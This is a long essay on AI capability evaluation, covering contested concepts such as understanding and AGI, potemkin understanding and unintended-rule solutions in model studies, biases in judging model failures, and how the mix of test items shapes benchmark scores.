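Often the gap appears because people using the word assumed that certain features went together. Shapiro and Roberts use the example of "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually brought it up. Once medicine could separate these roles, asking which woman was the real mother became fruitless. Language models raise a similar problem for "understanding". A student who can explain a proof fluently can usually also spot an error in it, so teachers treat the first ability as a sign of the second. A model may have one ability without the other, and the established use of "understanding" does not determine whether such a model understands the proof. People can decide the case by agreement, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms.

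*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to work by Wittgenstein that Waismann had seen, and criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters in evaluation because more testing will help if nobody has checked whether a model can spot errors in proofs, but not if people already know exactly what the model can do and still disagree about whether to call it understanding.

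Some disagreements about what a word means last because the word is a form of praise. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a sport like skittles but without points, judges or a season. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, others in direction, swerve or spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions. Every supporter knows that others disagree and keeps trying to convert them.

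For Gallie, an essentially contested concept names a valued and complex achievement. People can describe the achievement differently depending on how they rank its parts, and what counts as an instance can change with circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word. Gallie gives art and democracy as examples, and Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, adds medical professionalism. One camp stresses autonomy and the other accountability, and both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. They weight the same components differently, and neither has made a factual error.

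Gallie considers the objection that the supporters are merely confused, since one team is trying to bowl fast and another is trying to bowl straight. He answers that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same exemplar, a past team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play. This suggests checking whether separate names for the two senses would satisfy both sides. If they would, the two sides were only using one word for two different things. If both sides still want the old word, an evaluator who picks a definition is taking a side in their dispute.

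The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many scientific categories are clusters of properties that some causal process keeps together. For example, a duck that cannot quack is still a duck, and ducks have most of their typical features because of shared ancestry, development and physiology. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, call this the most prominent alternative to the view that each kind has an essence. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that it neglects many of the categories scientists use.

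Unlike mere resemblance, a causal cluster lets evaluators predict one ability from another. If one process produces both careful arithmetic and careful argument, seeing the first is a reason to expect the second. This prediction carries over to a new case only if the same process is at work there. Schooling and development may produce both abilities in people, while a model's training produces only one. Evaluators therefore need to test whether a model's abilities form a cluster, as one of the relations that a theory expects between constructs (its nomological network).

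### What an evaluator can do about it

The simplest approach is to stipulate a narrow meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the careful version of this "explication", which means replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a particular purpose better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach about as far as possible, basing intelligence on a single property, derived from analogy, and measuring it with a mathematical notion of indistinguishability. A large advantage of stipulation is that two teams that accept the same definition can check each other's results. The danger is that readers will take the score as a measure of the everyday concept. A modest name, such as "grade-school word-problem solving", helps prevent this.

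Evaluators can also specify which ways of passing a test do not count. Subramonian and colleagues found that researchers often disagree about the acceptable ways to perform a task, but many papers treat exploiting accidental patterns in a test set as unacceptable. Someone testing for an understanding of falling objects might also exclude retrieving stored answers, which would rule out LOOK-UP. People who cannot agree on a definition may still agree on such exclusions. The evaluator should write them down before running the test, because an exclusion added after a model has passed looks like changing the criteria to reject the result. Even then, passing shows only that the model did not use the excluded methods.

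A profile reports each feature separately instead of giving a single verdict. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) use the idea of family resemblance to argue that any one metric captures only one cluster of what a concept covers, so dropping the others loses information. Their main subject is fairness, where several standard metrics are mathematically incompatible except in special cases. A profile lets readers apply their own priorities, but it also lets a company advertise its best result and ignore the rest. A regulator who has to approve or refuse a system can't get that decision from a profile alone.

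For a yes-or-no decision, a better rule is to require a core feature plus some of the rest. Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose major depression this way. A patient must have at least five of nine symptoms, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. Two patients can have the same diagnosis with different symptoms. The rule depends on good reasons for choosing the core, and when a concept is contested, people usually disagree about which features are core.

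The last option is to build separate tests for rival conceptions. Unlike a profile, which divides one conception into parts, this approach applies each whole conception to the same system. For the two programs, one test would measure accuracy on ordinary cases, and another would look for a representation of the link between time and distance. Chen and colleagues do not endorse a single account of understanding, and their framework allows for a system to understand in one sense but not in another. This is the fairest way to treat a contested word because no definition is taken as the only correct one. However, it takes more work, and it fails for any conception that no one knows how to test, such as one that requires conscious experience.

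### Two systems and six features

Suppose a panel agrees on six features that are typical of good reasoning:

1. drawing conclusions that strictly follow from the premises
2. keeping a long argument free of errors
3. noticing when information is missing
4. coping with unfamiliar kinds of problem
5. revising a conclusion when new evidence arrives
6. weighing rival explanations of the same facts

System A reliably shows features 1 to 4, and system B shows features 3 to 6. A is something like a logician, and B is more like a doctor with an uncertain diagnosis. Whether each system counts as having the ability depends on the rule used to define it.

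| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All six features | fails | fails |
| At least four | passes | passes |
| At least four, including feature 1 | passes | fails |
| At least four, including feature 5 | fails | passes |

The two systems are the same in every row of the table. A newspaper could accurately report that neither can reason, that both can, or that only one can, depending on which rule it used.

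The rules also differ in how much variety they allow. Of the 64 possible combinations of six features, one satisfies "all six", 22 satisfy "at least four", and 16 satisfy "at least four, including feature 1". Under "at least four", no feature is common to every system that passes, but any two passing systems share at least two features. A and B share only features 3 and 4. If the panel lowered the threshold to three, two systems could both pass with nothing in common, and the critics of loose resemblance would have a valid objection.

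The panel could also give feature 1 double weight, which makes the maximum seven points, and require five. A would then pass with five points and B would fail with four. Unlike a core requirement, though, weights let strength in some features make up for weakness in others, so a system with features 2 to 6 would also score five and pass without feature 1.

If the buyer wants a system to check proofs, feature 1 should be the core and A is the better choice. For medical diagnosis, feature 5 is a stronger candidate for the core. To prevent anyone from picking a rule that makes a particular system win, the panel should choose its rule based on the buyer's purpose before it sees the results, and publish the profiles alongside the verdict.

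### Whether science should replace the everyday words

Some would say it is a mistake to attend so closely to everyday words. Chemists defined gold by its atomic number, not by how jewellers use the word, and a mature science of AI might likewise replace "reasoning" with technical terms of its own.

This is often right for explanation and prediction, and an evaluator who finds a better concept should use it. But atomic number works well as a definition of gold because all samples share a structure that explains how they behave. No one has found a comparable structure shared by everything people call reasoning, whether in humans or models, and the family resemblance among these cases suggests there may be none.

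People also classify things for purposes other than science. Shapiro and Roberts observe that it makes sense for cooks to group tomatoes with lettuce and for biologists to group them with oranges. They add that even the sciences do not need concepts that decide every possible case. Biologists need terms that work for creatures on this planet or ones with a similar history. People who rely on evaluations also ask their questions in everyday words. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can reason about a patient's symptoms gets little from a score on a technical construct unless someone explains how the construct relates to that ability. Explication therefore postpones some of the work, because someone must later translate the result back into everyday terms.

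### General intelligence as a cluster or a contested term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises all these difficulties. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) traces how the term's meaning shifted as it spread from technical papers into wider use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many conflicting definitions. An early one, from 1997, describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could work in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no reference to brains or work.

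*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into four families and finds a weakness in each. Some definitions count the tasks that a system performs as well as a competent person, but the list of possible tasks is endless. Others require the ability to learn new tasks but don't explain what learning involves, so very broad training could be mistaken for it. A third family lists component abilities, but no such list is complete. The rest are based on a single mechanism behind intelligence and remain aspirational. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the phrase "human-level" because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and no one has fixed which people, tasks or resources the comparison should use.

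Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes treating general intelligence as a property cluster in Boyd's sense, meaning a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. He is responding to a test battery by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scores ten domains, including reasoning, memory and processing speed, each worth 10% of the total. He objects that equal weighting penalizes a system that retains nothing no more than a slow one. He also objects to testing only once, because an ability might disappear by the next session.

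Reynolds's alternative weights each domain partly by how strongly it correlates with general ability in people and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights do not resolve his complaint, because long-term storage gets 7% and processing speed 6%, so the two still count almost equally. A system that scored zero in storage and perfectly in every other domain would get 90 under equal weights and 93 under his. If a system that cannot retain anything should not count as generally intelligent, as he suggests, storage should be part of a required core. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and admits that correlations among people are a poor substitute for experiments on AI systems.

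His proposal for repeated testing is more promising. The evaluator measures the ten scores, changes the conditions (by adding a delay or removing a tool, say) and measures them again. If *r* is the average correlation between the original profile and the later ones, the profile stability index is (1 + *r*)/2. A value of 1 means that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed the same. But a uniform drop doesn't change a correlation, so a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a 1, and the index therefore needs to be reported with the raw scores. Reynolds adds separate measures of whether a system retains what someone has taught it and whether it corrects its own mistakes. The first deals with the memory problem better than his weights do.

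*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) treats AGI as a contested term. Calling something intelligent praises it, intelligence has many parts, and the concept changes with new cases, much as Gallie's account of contested concepts requires. The paper leaves open whether the rival parties accept a common exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but people who define AGI by its economic output may not accept it.

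The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against rival definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and one position did not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the results alone, so others need to check the exact pattern, though there is little doubt that the definitions disagree.

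Because so much can depend on the verdict, the paper also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further, arguing that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it. A financial interest in a definition is a good reason to want someone else to choose the one used in a law or contract, even though it does not make the definition wrong.

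In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to discover the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who defined AGI by this test would therefore still have to specify the set-up.

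Aguilera Briones expects that evidence about capabilities alone will not end the dispute. That is plausible while systems resemble A and B, each strong where the other is weak. A system with all six features would pass every rule in the table, so the choice between rules would no longer affect the verdict. But Gallie would expect the argument to continue, because the parties can change what they count as the achievement, and someone could always propose a seventh feature.

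## Deciding whether evidence that suffices for people suffices for a model

Many tests of language models were first written for people, such as school exams, mathematics competitions and medical licensing exams. Once evaluators have decided what an ability includes, they can often find an existing exam for it, along with years of evidence that the exam separates people who have the ability from people who lack it. Whether that evidence applies to a model depends on why the exam works for people.

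Someone who passes a sixty-question bookkeeping exam can nearly always do many things the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that an invoice has been entered twice, asking about a missing receipt, or questioning a £40,000 bill for coffee. Examiners can leave these skills out because nearly everyone who learns enough bookkeeping to pass also picks them up. A model might pass the same exam and still record the coffee bill without questioning it.

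### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. A concept, such as the haiku, comes with a set of relevant texts, including proposed definitions and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each text the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal group of texts for which the following is true:

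if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the whole concept. The set of questions can be small because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake.

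A model may have misunderstandings that no person has. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. They conclude that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough for every wrong interpretation open to a model, however strange, to lead to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. Teachers know their pupils' usual mistakes from long experience, but nobody has a comparable list for models.

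A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way. But it is doubtful whether the score also predicts how the model will handle a duplicate invoice.

### Continuing a series and reading aloud

Wittgenstein examines this kind of step in *Philosophical Investigations*, where a teacher trains a pupil to write out the natural numbers. The pupil has to succeed often, not just once in a hundred attempts, but Wittgenstein says nobody can state how far the pupil must continue before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein still counts what the pupil does with the series as a criterion of his understanding, in response to the view that mastery is a state inside the pupil and the written numbers merely result from it.

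In another example, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B, who is watching, says he can go on. B may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply felt that it was easy and carried on. None of these is what "B understands" means, since the formula could occur to someone who did not understand. According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances justify B in saying he can go on. B has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and experience shows a connection between thinking of the formula and continuing the series.

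A model can produce the same formula, but it was not taught algebra the way people are, and the evidence that stating the formula goes with continuing correctly comes from people. Evaluators can gather similar evidence about models by checking whether those that state a formula also use it correctly.

The standard can differ even between two people. Wittgenstein here uses "reading" to mean only turning print into speech (or copying it, or playing from a score), with or without understanding it. A practised reader who reads a newspaper aloud while thinking of something else is still reading. A beginner may pronounce some of the same words correctly, but his teacher says that he is not really reading them, because he guessed them from the context or knew them by heart. The same thing may be going through both their minds as they say a given word. Feelings don't settle the matter either. A fluent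 reader on a drug might read an unfamiliar text with the sensation of reciting it from memory, and it would be odd to conclude that he was not reading. Wittgenstein writes that "in different circumstances we apply different criteria for a person's reading".

Wittgenstein also imagines a trainer who turns people, or creatures of some other kind, into living reading-machines. At first a pupil occasionally makes roughly the right sound by accident. Later the trainer says the pupil can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word was the first the pupil really read, unless someone stipulates an answer, such as the first of the first fifty words the pupil reads correctly in a row. A pass mark for a model is stipulated in the same way.

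All these practices depend on facts so general that people rarely mention them. Wittgenstein remarks that weighing cheese to set its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese frequently grew or shrank for no obvious reason. This would be true even if the balance worked perfectly. A well-made bookkeeping exam can also lose its point if the candidates lack the abilities that usually accompany a pass.

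### Criteria and what defeats them

"Criterion" here has a different sense from a benchmark's success criterion. Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, explains it with football. The criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play, because that is what "goal" means in the game. Someone outside the stadium can tell from a roar that the home team has scored, but only because goals usually make crowds roar. Wittgenstein occasionally calls such evidence a symptom. Criteria can change. The heart's stopping used to be the criterion of death, but the law in some countries now uses loss of brain function instead.

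For abilities, a criterion is usually less final than it is in football. Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, lists five features that interpreters of Wittgenstein usually give to criteria:

- A claim typically has several criteria.
- Anyone can observe whether a criterion holds.
- A criterion is necessarily good evidence for the claim, and so helps to fix what the claim means.
- Seeing that it holds can give knowledge that is proof against scepticism.
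- Further information can still turn up and defeat the claim.

Wright doubts that the concept, understood this way, is coherent, and the last two features are in tension. An evaluator can drop the sceptic-proof knowledge and keep the idea of defeat.

A man who looks at a line of Russian and pronounces it correctly has met an ordinary criterion for being able to read Cyrillic script. If we then learn that he had memorized the line, his performance no longer supports the claim that he can read the script, even though he pronounced it just as well. Examiners know the usual ways a person's pass can mislead, including cheating and rote learning, and guard against them with invigilators and new questions, but they still have to find out the usual ways a model's pass can mislead.

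Hanna (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, agrees that reading has a family of criteria rather than a single criterion, but adds that the letters always guide the reader. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, in which a relevant change to the query should change the output. Wittgenstein is more cautious about guidance, because he sees nothing obviously common to being guided by a dance partner, by a path across a field and by a hand dragging someone along.

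### Correct definitions and incorrect use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, then judged whether given examples were instances of it, produced new examples under stated constraints, and edited examples so that they would or would not qualify. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples that the models judged. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum.

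The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Even when a model had defined the concept correctly, it failed at producing examples 40% of the time and at editing them equally often. The models judged examples wrongly a little over a quarter of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues published this failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to rhyme when asked to write in it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

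That last step suggests inconsistency more than a stable wrong idea. To measure inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify their own output in a separate query. The paper reports double the rate of disagreement between the two, which was about 11% overall and 32% for GPT-4o before doubling.

In another procedure, a model that had answered a question from MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions, wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the procedure misses cases where a model approves its own mistake. But some of the conflicts may be slips. In their illustration, Claude correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were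 brothers are third cousins, and then fails to agree with that answer. It may have known what a third cousin is but lost count of the generations.

The study's evidence about people is its weakest part, because no human participants took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues instead show examples of failures that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may disagree about whether a Reddit post shows it. The results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept, and weaker evidence that people are different. A stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, only modestly improved the prediction of further success.

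The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, were added for the consistency and self-grading procedures. None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the rates are no guide to current models. The method still applies to current models, and the self-grading version needs no human labels.

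### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can also get a task right in a way that gives little evidence of the ability being tested. Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test should reveal. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for the gap between the two by collecting reasons as well as answers.

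The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the puzzles either as images or as text, with a number for each colour. The models returned a finished grid and stated the rule. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people worked from images.

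The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captured the idea behind the puzzle, an unintended one fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect one did not fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number (an arbitrary label), and removing the first two. This rule worked on the demonstrations but produced the wrong final grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the values that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

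The table gives percentages for models with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. In the last column, the models worked on text puzzles and people worked on image puzzles.

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 |
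| People | not tested | 73.0 | about 7 |

o3 scored slightly higher than people on text puzzles, but excluding correct answers based on unintended or incorrect rules lowers its score to at most 55% and people's to 68%. The 68% is generous because it includes answers whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify, which make up about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, people's score would drop to 54% and they would no longer have a lead over o3.

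The formats also differed. People who saw numbers in place of colours might have sorted them too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the inference from high scores on the text version to humanlike abstraction. That is fair, and the inference looks weak whatever people would have done with numbers, but the difference between 27% and 7% may partly reflect the format.

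The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule, so the rule is a reasonable guide, but this doesn't prove that the model used it. When the models repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, the classification of their rules stayed the same in only 54 to 56% of eligible cases, so one unintended rule is weak evidence of how a model will approach that puzzle next time.

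With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, so they could produce a wrong grid even when they understood the rule.

Beger and colleagues did not test newer models. Higher scores from those models would not, on their own, show which rules the models used.

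### How evaluators underrate models

The image puzzles illustrate a mistake that evaluators seldom look for. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers readily question a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. In linguistics, the distinction between performance and competence has served as a reason to dismiss language models altogether. Millière (2024) suggests in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this may be premature. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so the word need not imply humanlike knowledge.

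Auxiliary oversight means inferring from a model's failure that it lacks an ability, without considering what else could have caused the failure. One possible cause is a task demand unrelated to the ability. To test whether a model tracks English grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. The direct question also requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which many competent speakers find hard.

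A model may also have too little computation for the problem. Letting it write out intermediate steps can turn failure into success. So can extra rounds of computation in an experimental model that refines its internal state without writing anything. In one problem, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

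The third cause is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Some developed a general method but kept doing badly on new sums until the answers they had memorised earlier faded.

Unequal test conditions can produce a false difference in ability between people and models. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects with distant verbs in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test. After he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people saw.

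Deciding whether a task demand is a hindrance is harder when the demand is close to the ability being tested. Models did well at completing analogies between strings of letters, but got worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without software, and that the failures therefore showed nothing about analogy. But people have to keep track of positions too, and this could reasonably be considered part of reasoning by analogy in an unfamiliar setting. Evaluators have to settle whether it is when they define the construct. Otherwise, a defender could blame every failure on some hindrance, and no result would count against a model. To defend a model fairly, someone has to name the hindrance, remove it without supplying the answer, and show that the score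 rises.

The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if its method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is. By that standard, a network that stores a huge table of sums cannot add, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a network with a general method for addition can, even if no person has ever used that method.

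That standard also works for the grid puzzles. Gemini's rule is defective because renumbering the colours could change its output, even though the puzzle would be the same. A rule that no human would think of would still be a good way to solve the puzzles if it worked after renumbering and on new grids. Using it would count against the model only if the claim was about humanlike abstraction.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that humans are the right standard because they are the only undisputed case of language-driven cognition and the source of the models' training data. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but not a set of necessary conditions. If a definition of reasoning required a biological brain, models would fail it as a matter of logic, and no experiment would be relevant. This answers people who demand human methods on principle, but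 an employer may have a practical reason to prefer them. A system that does bookkeeping in roughly the way a person does is more likely to have the abilities that a test doesn't measure but that people who pass it tend to have.

### Whether a model follows rules at all

Some philosophers think better tests would not help settle certain claims. Wittgenstein remarks that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of using signposts, and that there could not have been just one occasion in history on which someone obeyed a rule. On a common reading, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which people correct one another.

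Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models have no part in such practices. If a bookkeeper says that the total is £500, others can challenge her, ask for reasons and hold her responsible. If a model outputs the same sentence, people decide whether it is correct and what standing it has, and they answer for the consequences. Fenoglio concludes that a model undertakes no commitments, however capable it becomes, because a commitment requires a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can impose sanctions and the speaker bears the consequences. He accepts that no behavioural evidence could establish this.

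The evidence hardest to reconcile with Fenoglio's view comes from research on how models represent themselves. Models can partly predict their own behaviour and describe tendencies they acquired in training. In one experiment, a researcher planted representations of known concepts in a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes report them, though unreliably. Fenoglio replies that these are causal connections between a state and a report. A thermometer's reading also depends on its state, but nobody expects a thermometer to justify its reading.

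On Fenoglio's position, models fall outside practices of correction even though developers correct them during training, because a model does not answer for what it said or correct others as an equal.

Wittgenstein's own example of the living reading-machines offers one reply. The trainer says that a pupil can read because of how he reacts to written signs. The trainer supplies the standard, and Wittgenstein doesn't say whether the pupil could defend his reading or criticise anyone else's. If meeting the trainer's standard is enough for reading aloud, it should be enough for adding, translating or finding bugs. But by Hertzberg's count, 39 of the 41 remarks in the book that contain the word "criterion" concern things we say of persons, so the book gives limited guidance about machines.

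What an evaluator wants to claim also matters. A capability claim requires outputs that reliably meet a standard, and the standard can be entirely ours, as it is when a chemist says that an enzyme can digest a protein. Fenoglio's description, in which people set the standard and judge the output, fits grading well. Millière and Rathkopf would object to defining an ability so that no experiment could show that a model has it. Fenoglio would answer that he is describing a standing, not an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems that standing.

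The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe a model's test results than about the results themselves. A high score can show that a model prepares accurate accounts, but not that it vouches for them, because vouching means being answerable if they turn out to be wrong.

### Four ways to use or replace the human test

An evaluator can keep the bookkeeping exam and claim only that the model "answers questions of this kind as well as people who pass". This takes little work, and it is enough if the model will only answer such questions. But a firm that hands its accounts over to the model also relies on abilities the exam doesn't test, and a pass is weak evidence of those.

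To compare people with models, an evaluator should test both under matching conditions, with the same instructions, practice examples and reference books. Identical materials can still differ in difficulty. A table printed as an image may be easy for a person to read and nearly useless to a model, as the grid puzzles showed, so the evaluator may have to change the format for one of them and report the change. Matching the conditions also doesn't establish that the model has the abilities the exam's designers assumed test-takers would have.

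When a correct answer could come from a bad method, it helps to check how the model reached it. The evaluator can ask for the rule, change details that should not matter, or examine the network. Millière and Rathkopf consider examining the network the most direct way to learn whether a hindrance caused a failure, but warn that researchers can find a pattern in a network that contributes little to its behavior. Wittgenstein makes the related point about dispositions that, to speak of a state of the apparatus, we need some knowledge of its construction apart from what it does. Asking for rules is easier, but the answers may be unfaithful, and Beger and colleagues had to classify the rules their models stated by hand.

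The last option is a test written for models, which covers what examiners can safely leave out when testing people. For bookkeeping, it would mix duplicate invoices, missing receipts and absurd prices in with ordinary entries. It would also ask the model to apply each concept it can define. Such a test has no track record. Until evaluators know how models typically go wrong, they cannot choose a few questions to represent the rest, so the test will have to be longer than the human exam. A new model with different weaknesses may also make parts of it obsolete. The test is still worth the trouble for a firm that wants its books kept, because a higher mark on the sixty questions would not show whether the model would question the coffee entry.

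## Choosing tasks that require the ability

A bookkeeping test for models might contain 200 ledger entries. The test's designer has to decide how many are ordinary, how many involve a duplicate invoice or a missing receipt, and how many have an absurd price, like a £40,000 coffee bill. These choices can change a score by more than the usual gap between two models, even if every item is sound and the grader makes no mistakes.

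### From a definition to a set of items

The evaluator starts by describing the range of tasks that the claim covers. For "M can keep the books of a small shop", the range is every transaction such a shop might record in a year. The evaluator then divides the range into kinds that probably differ in difficulty, such as routine sales, refunds and duplicate invoices, and draws items from each kind. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Drawing at random from the whole range is simpler but may produce very few of the rare kinds. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used either method.

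Evaluators can't randomly sample from all possible reasoning problems because nobody can list them all. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that good statistics are not enough for content validity, and that evaluators must also give theoretical reasons for their choice of tasks, items and measure of error. Those reasons naturally come from the definition of the ability. For example, if a panel has named six features of good reasoning, the test needs items for all six.

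For jobs, lists of required tasks already exist. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists 18,796 task requirements across 923 occupations. The researchers picked out skills that computer-based occupations share and built tasks for each skill. They then checked which occupations' requirements the tasks represented, so they could report what share of employment the tasks cover.

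The last step is to record what the test leaves out. For example, a shop with employees needs to know if the shop test has no payroll items.

### A job with routine and unusual cases

Suppose that 70% of the shop's entries are routine and 30% are unusual. M gets 90% of the routine entries right and 40% of the unusual ones. Its success rate on the whole job is

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 40% = 63% + 12% = 75%

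Routine entries are easier to collect and grade, so the test may end up with 95% routine items. M's score is then

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 85.5% + 2% = 87.5%

The extra 12.5 points come entirely from the mix of items. The mix can also reverse a ranking. A second model, N, that gets 80% of both kinds of items right would score 80% on both the job and the test. M would then score 7.5 points higher than N on the test, even though N is better at the bookkeeping.

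If every item is labelled by kind, the evaluator can correct the total by weighting the two scores by the job's proportions. The correction is imprecise when one kind is scarce. A 200-item test with 95% routine items has only ten unusual ones, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way on the corrected 75%. With 140 routine and 60 unusual items, the margin is about five points. A hundred of each gives about the same margin on the corrected total and measures the unusual cases more precisely. A test can therefore contain a much larger share of rare cases than the job does, provided the evaluator reweights the total.

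These proportions come from one shop. In a shop where half the entries are unusual, M would get 65% right. Readers can calculate this only if the evaluator publishes separate scores for each kind of entry.

### Missing parts and extra demands

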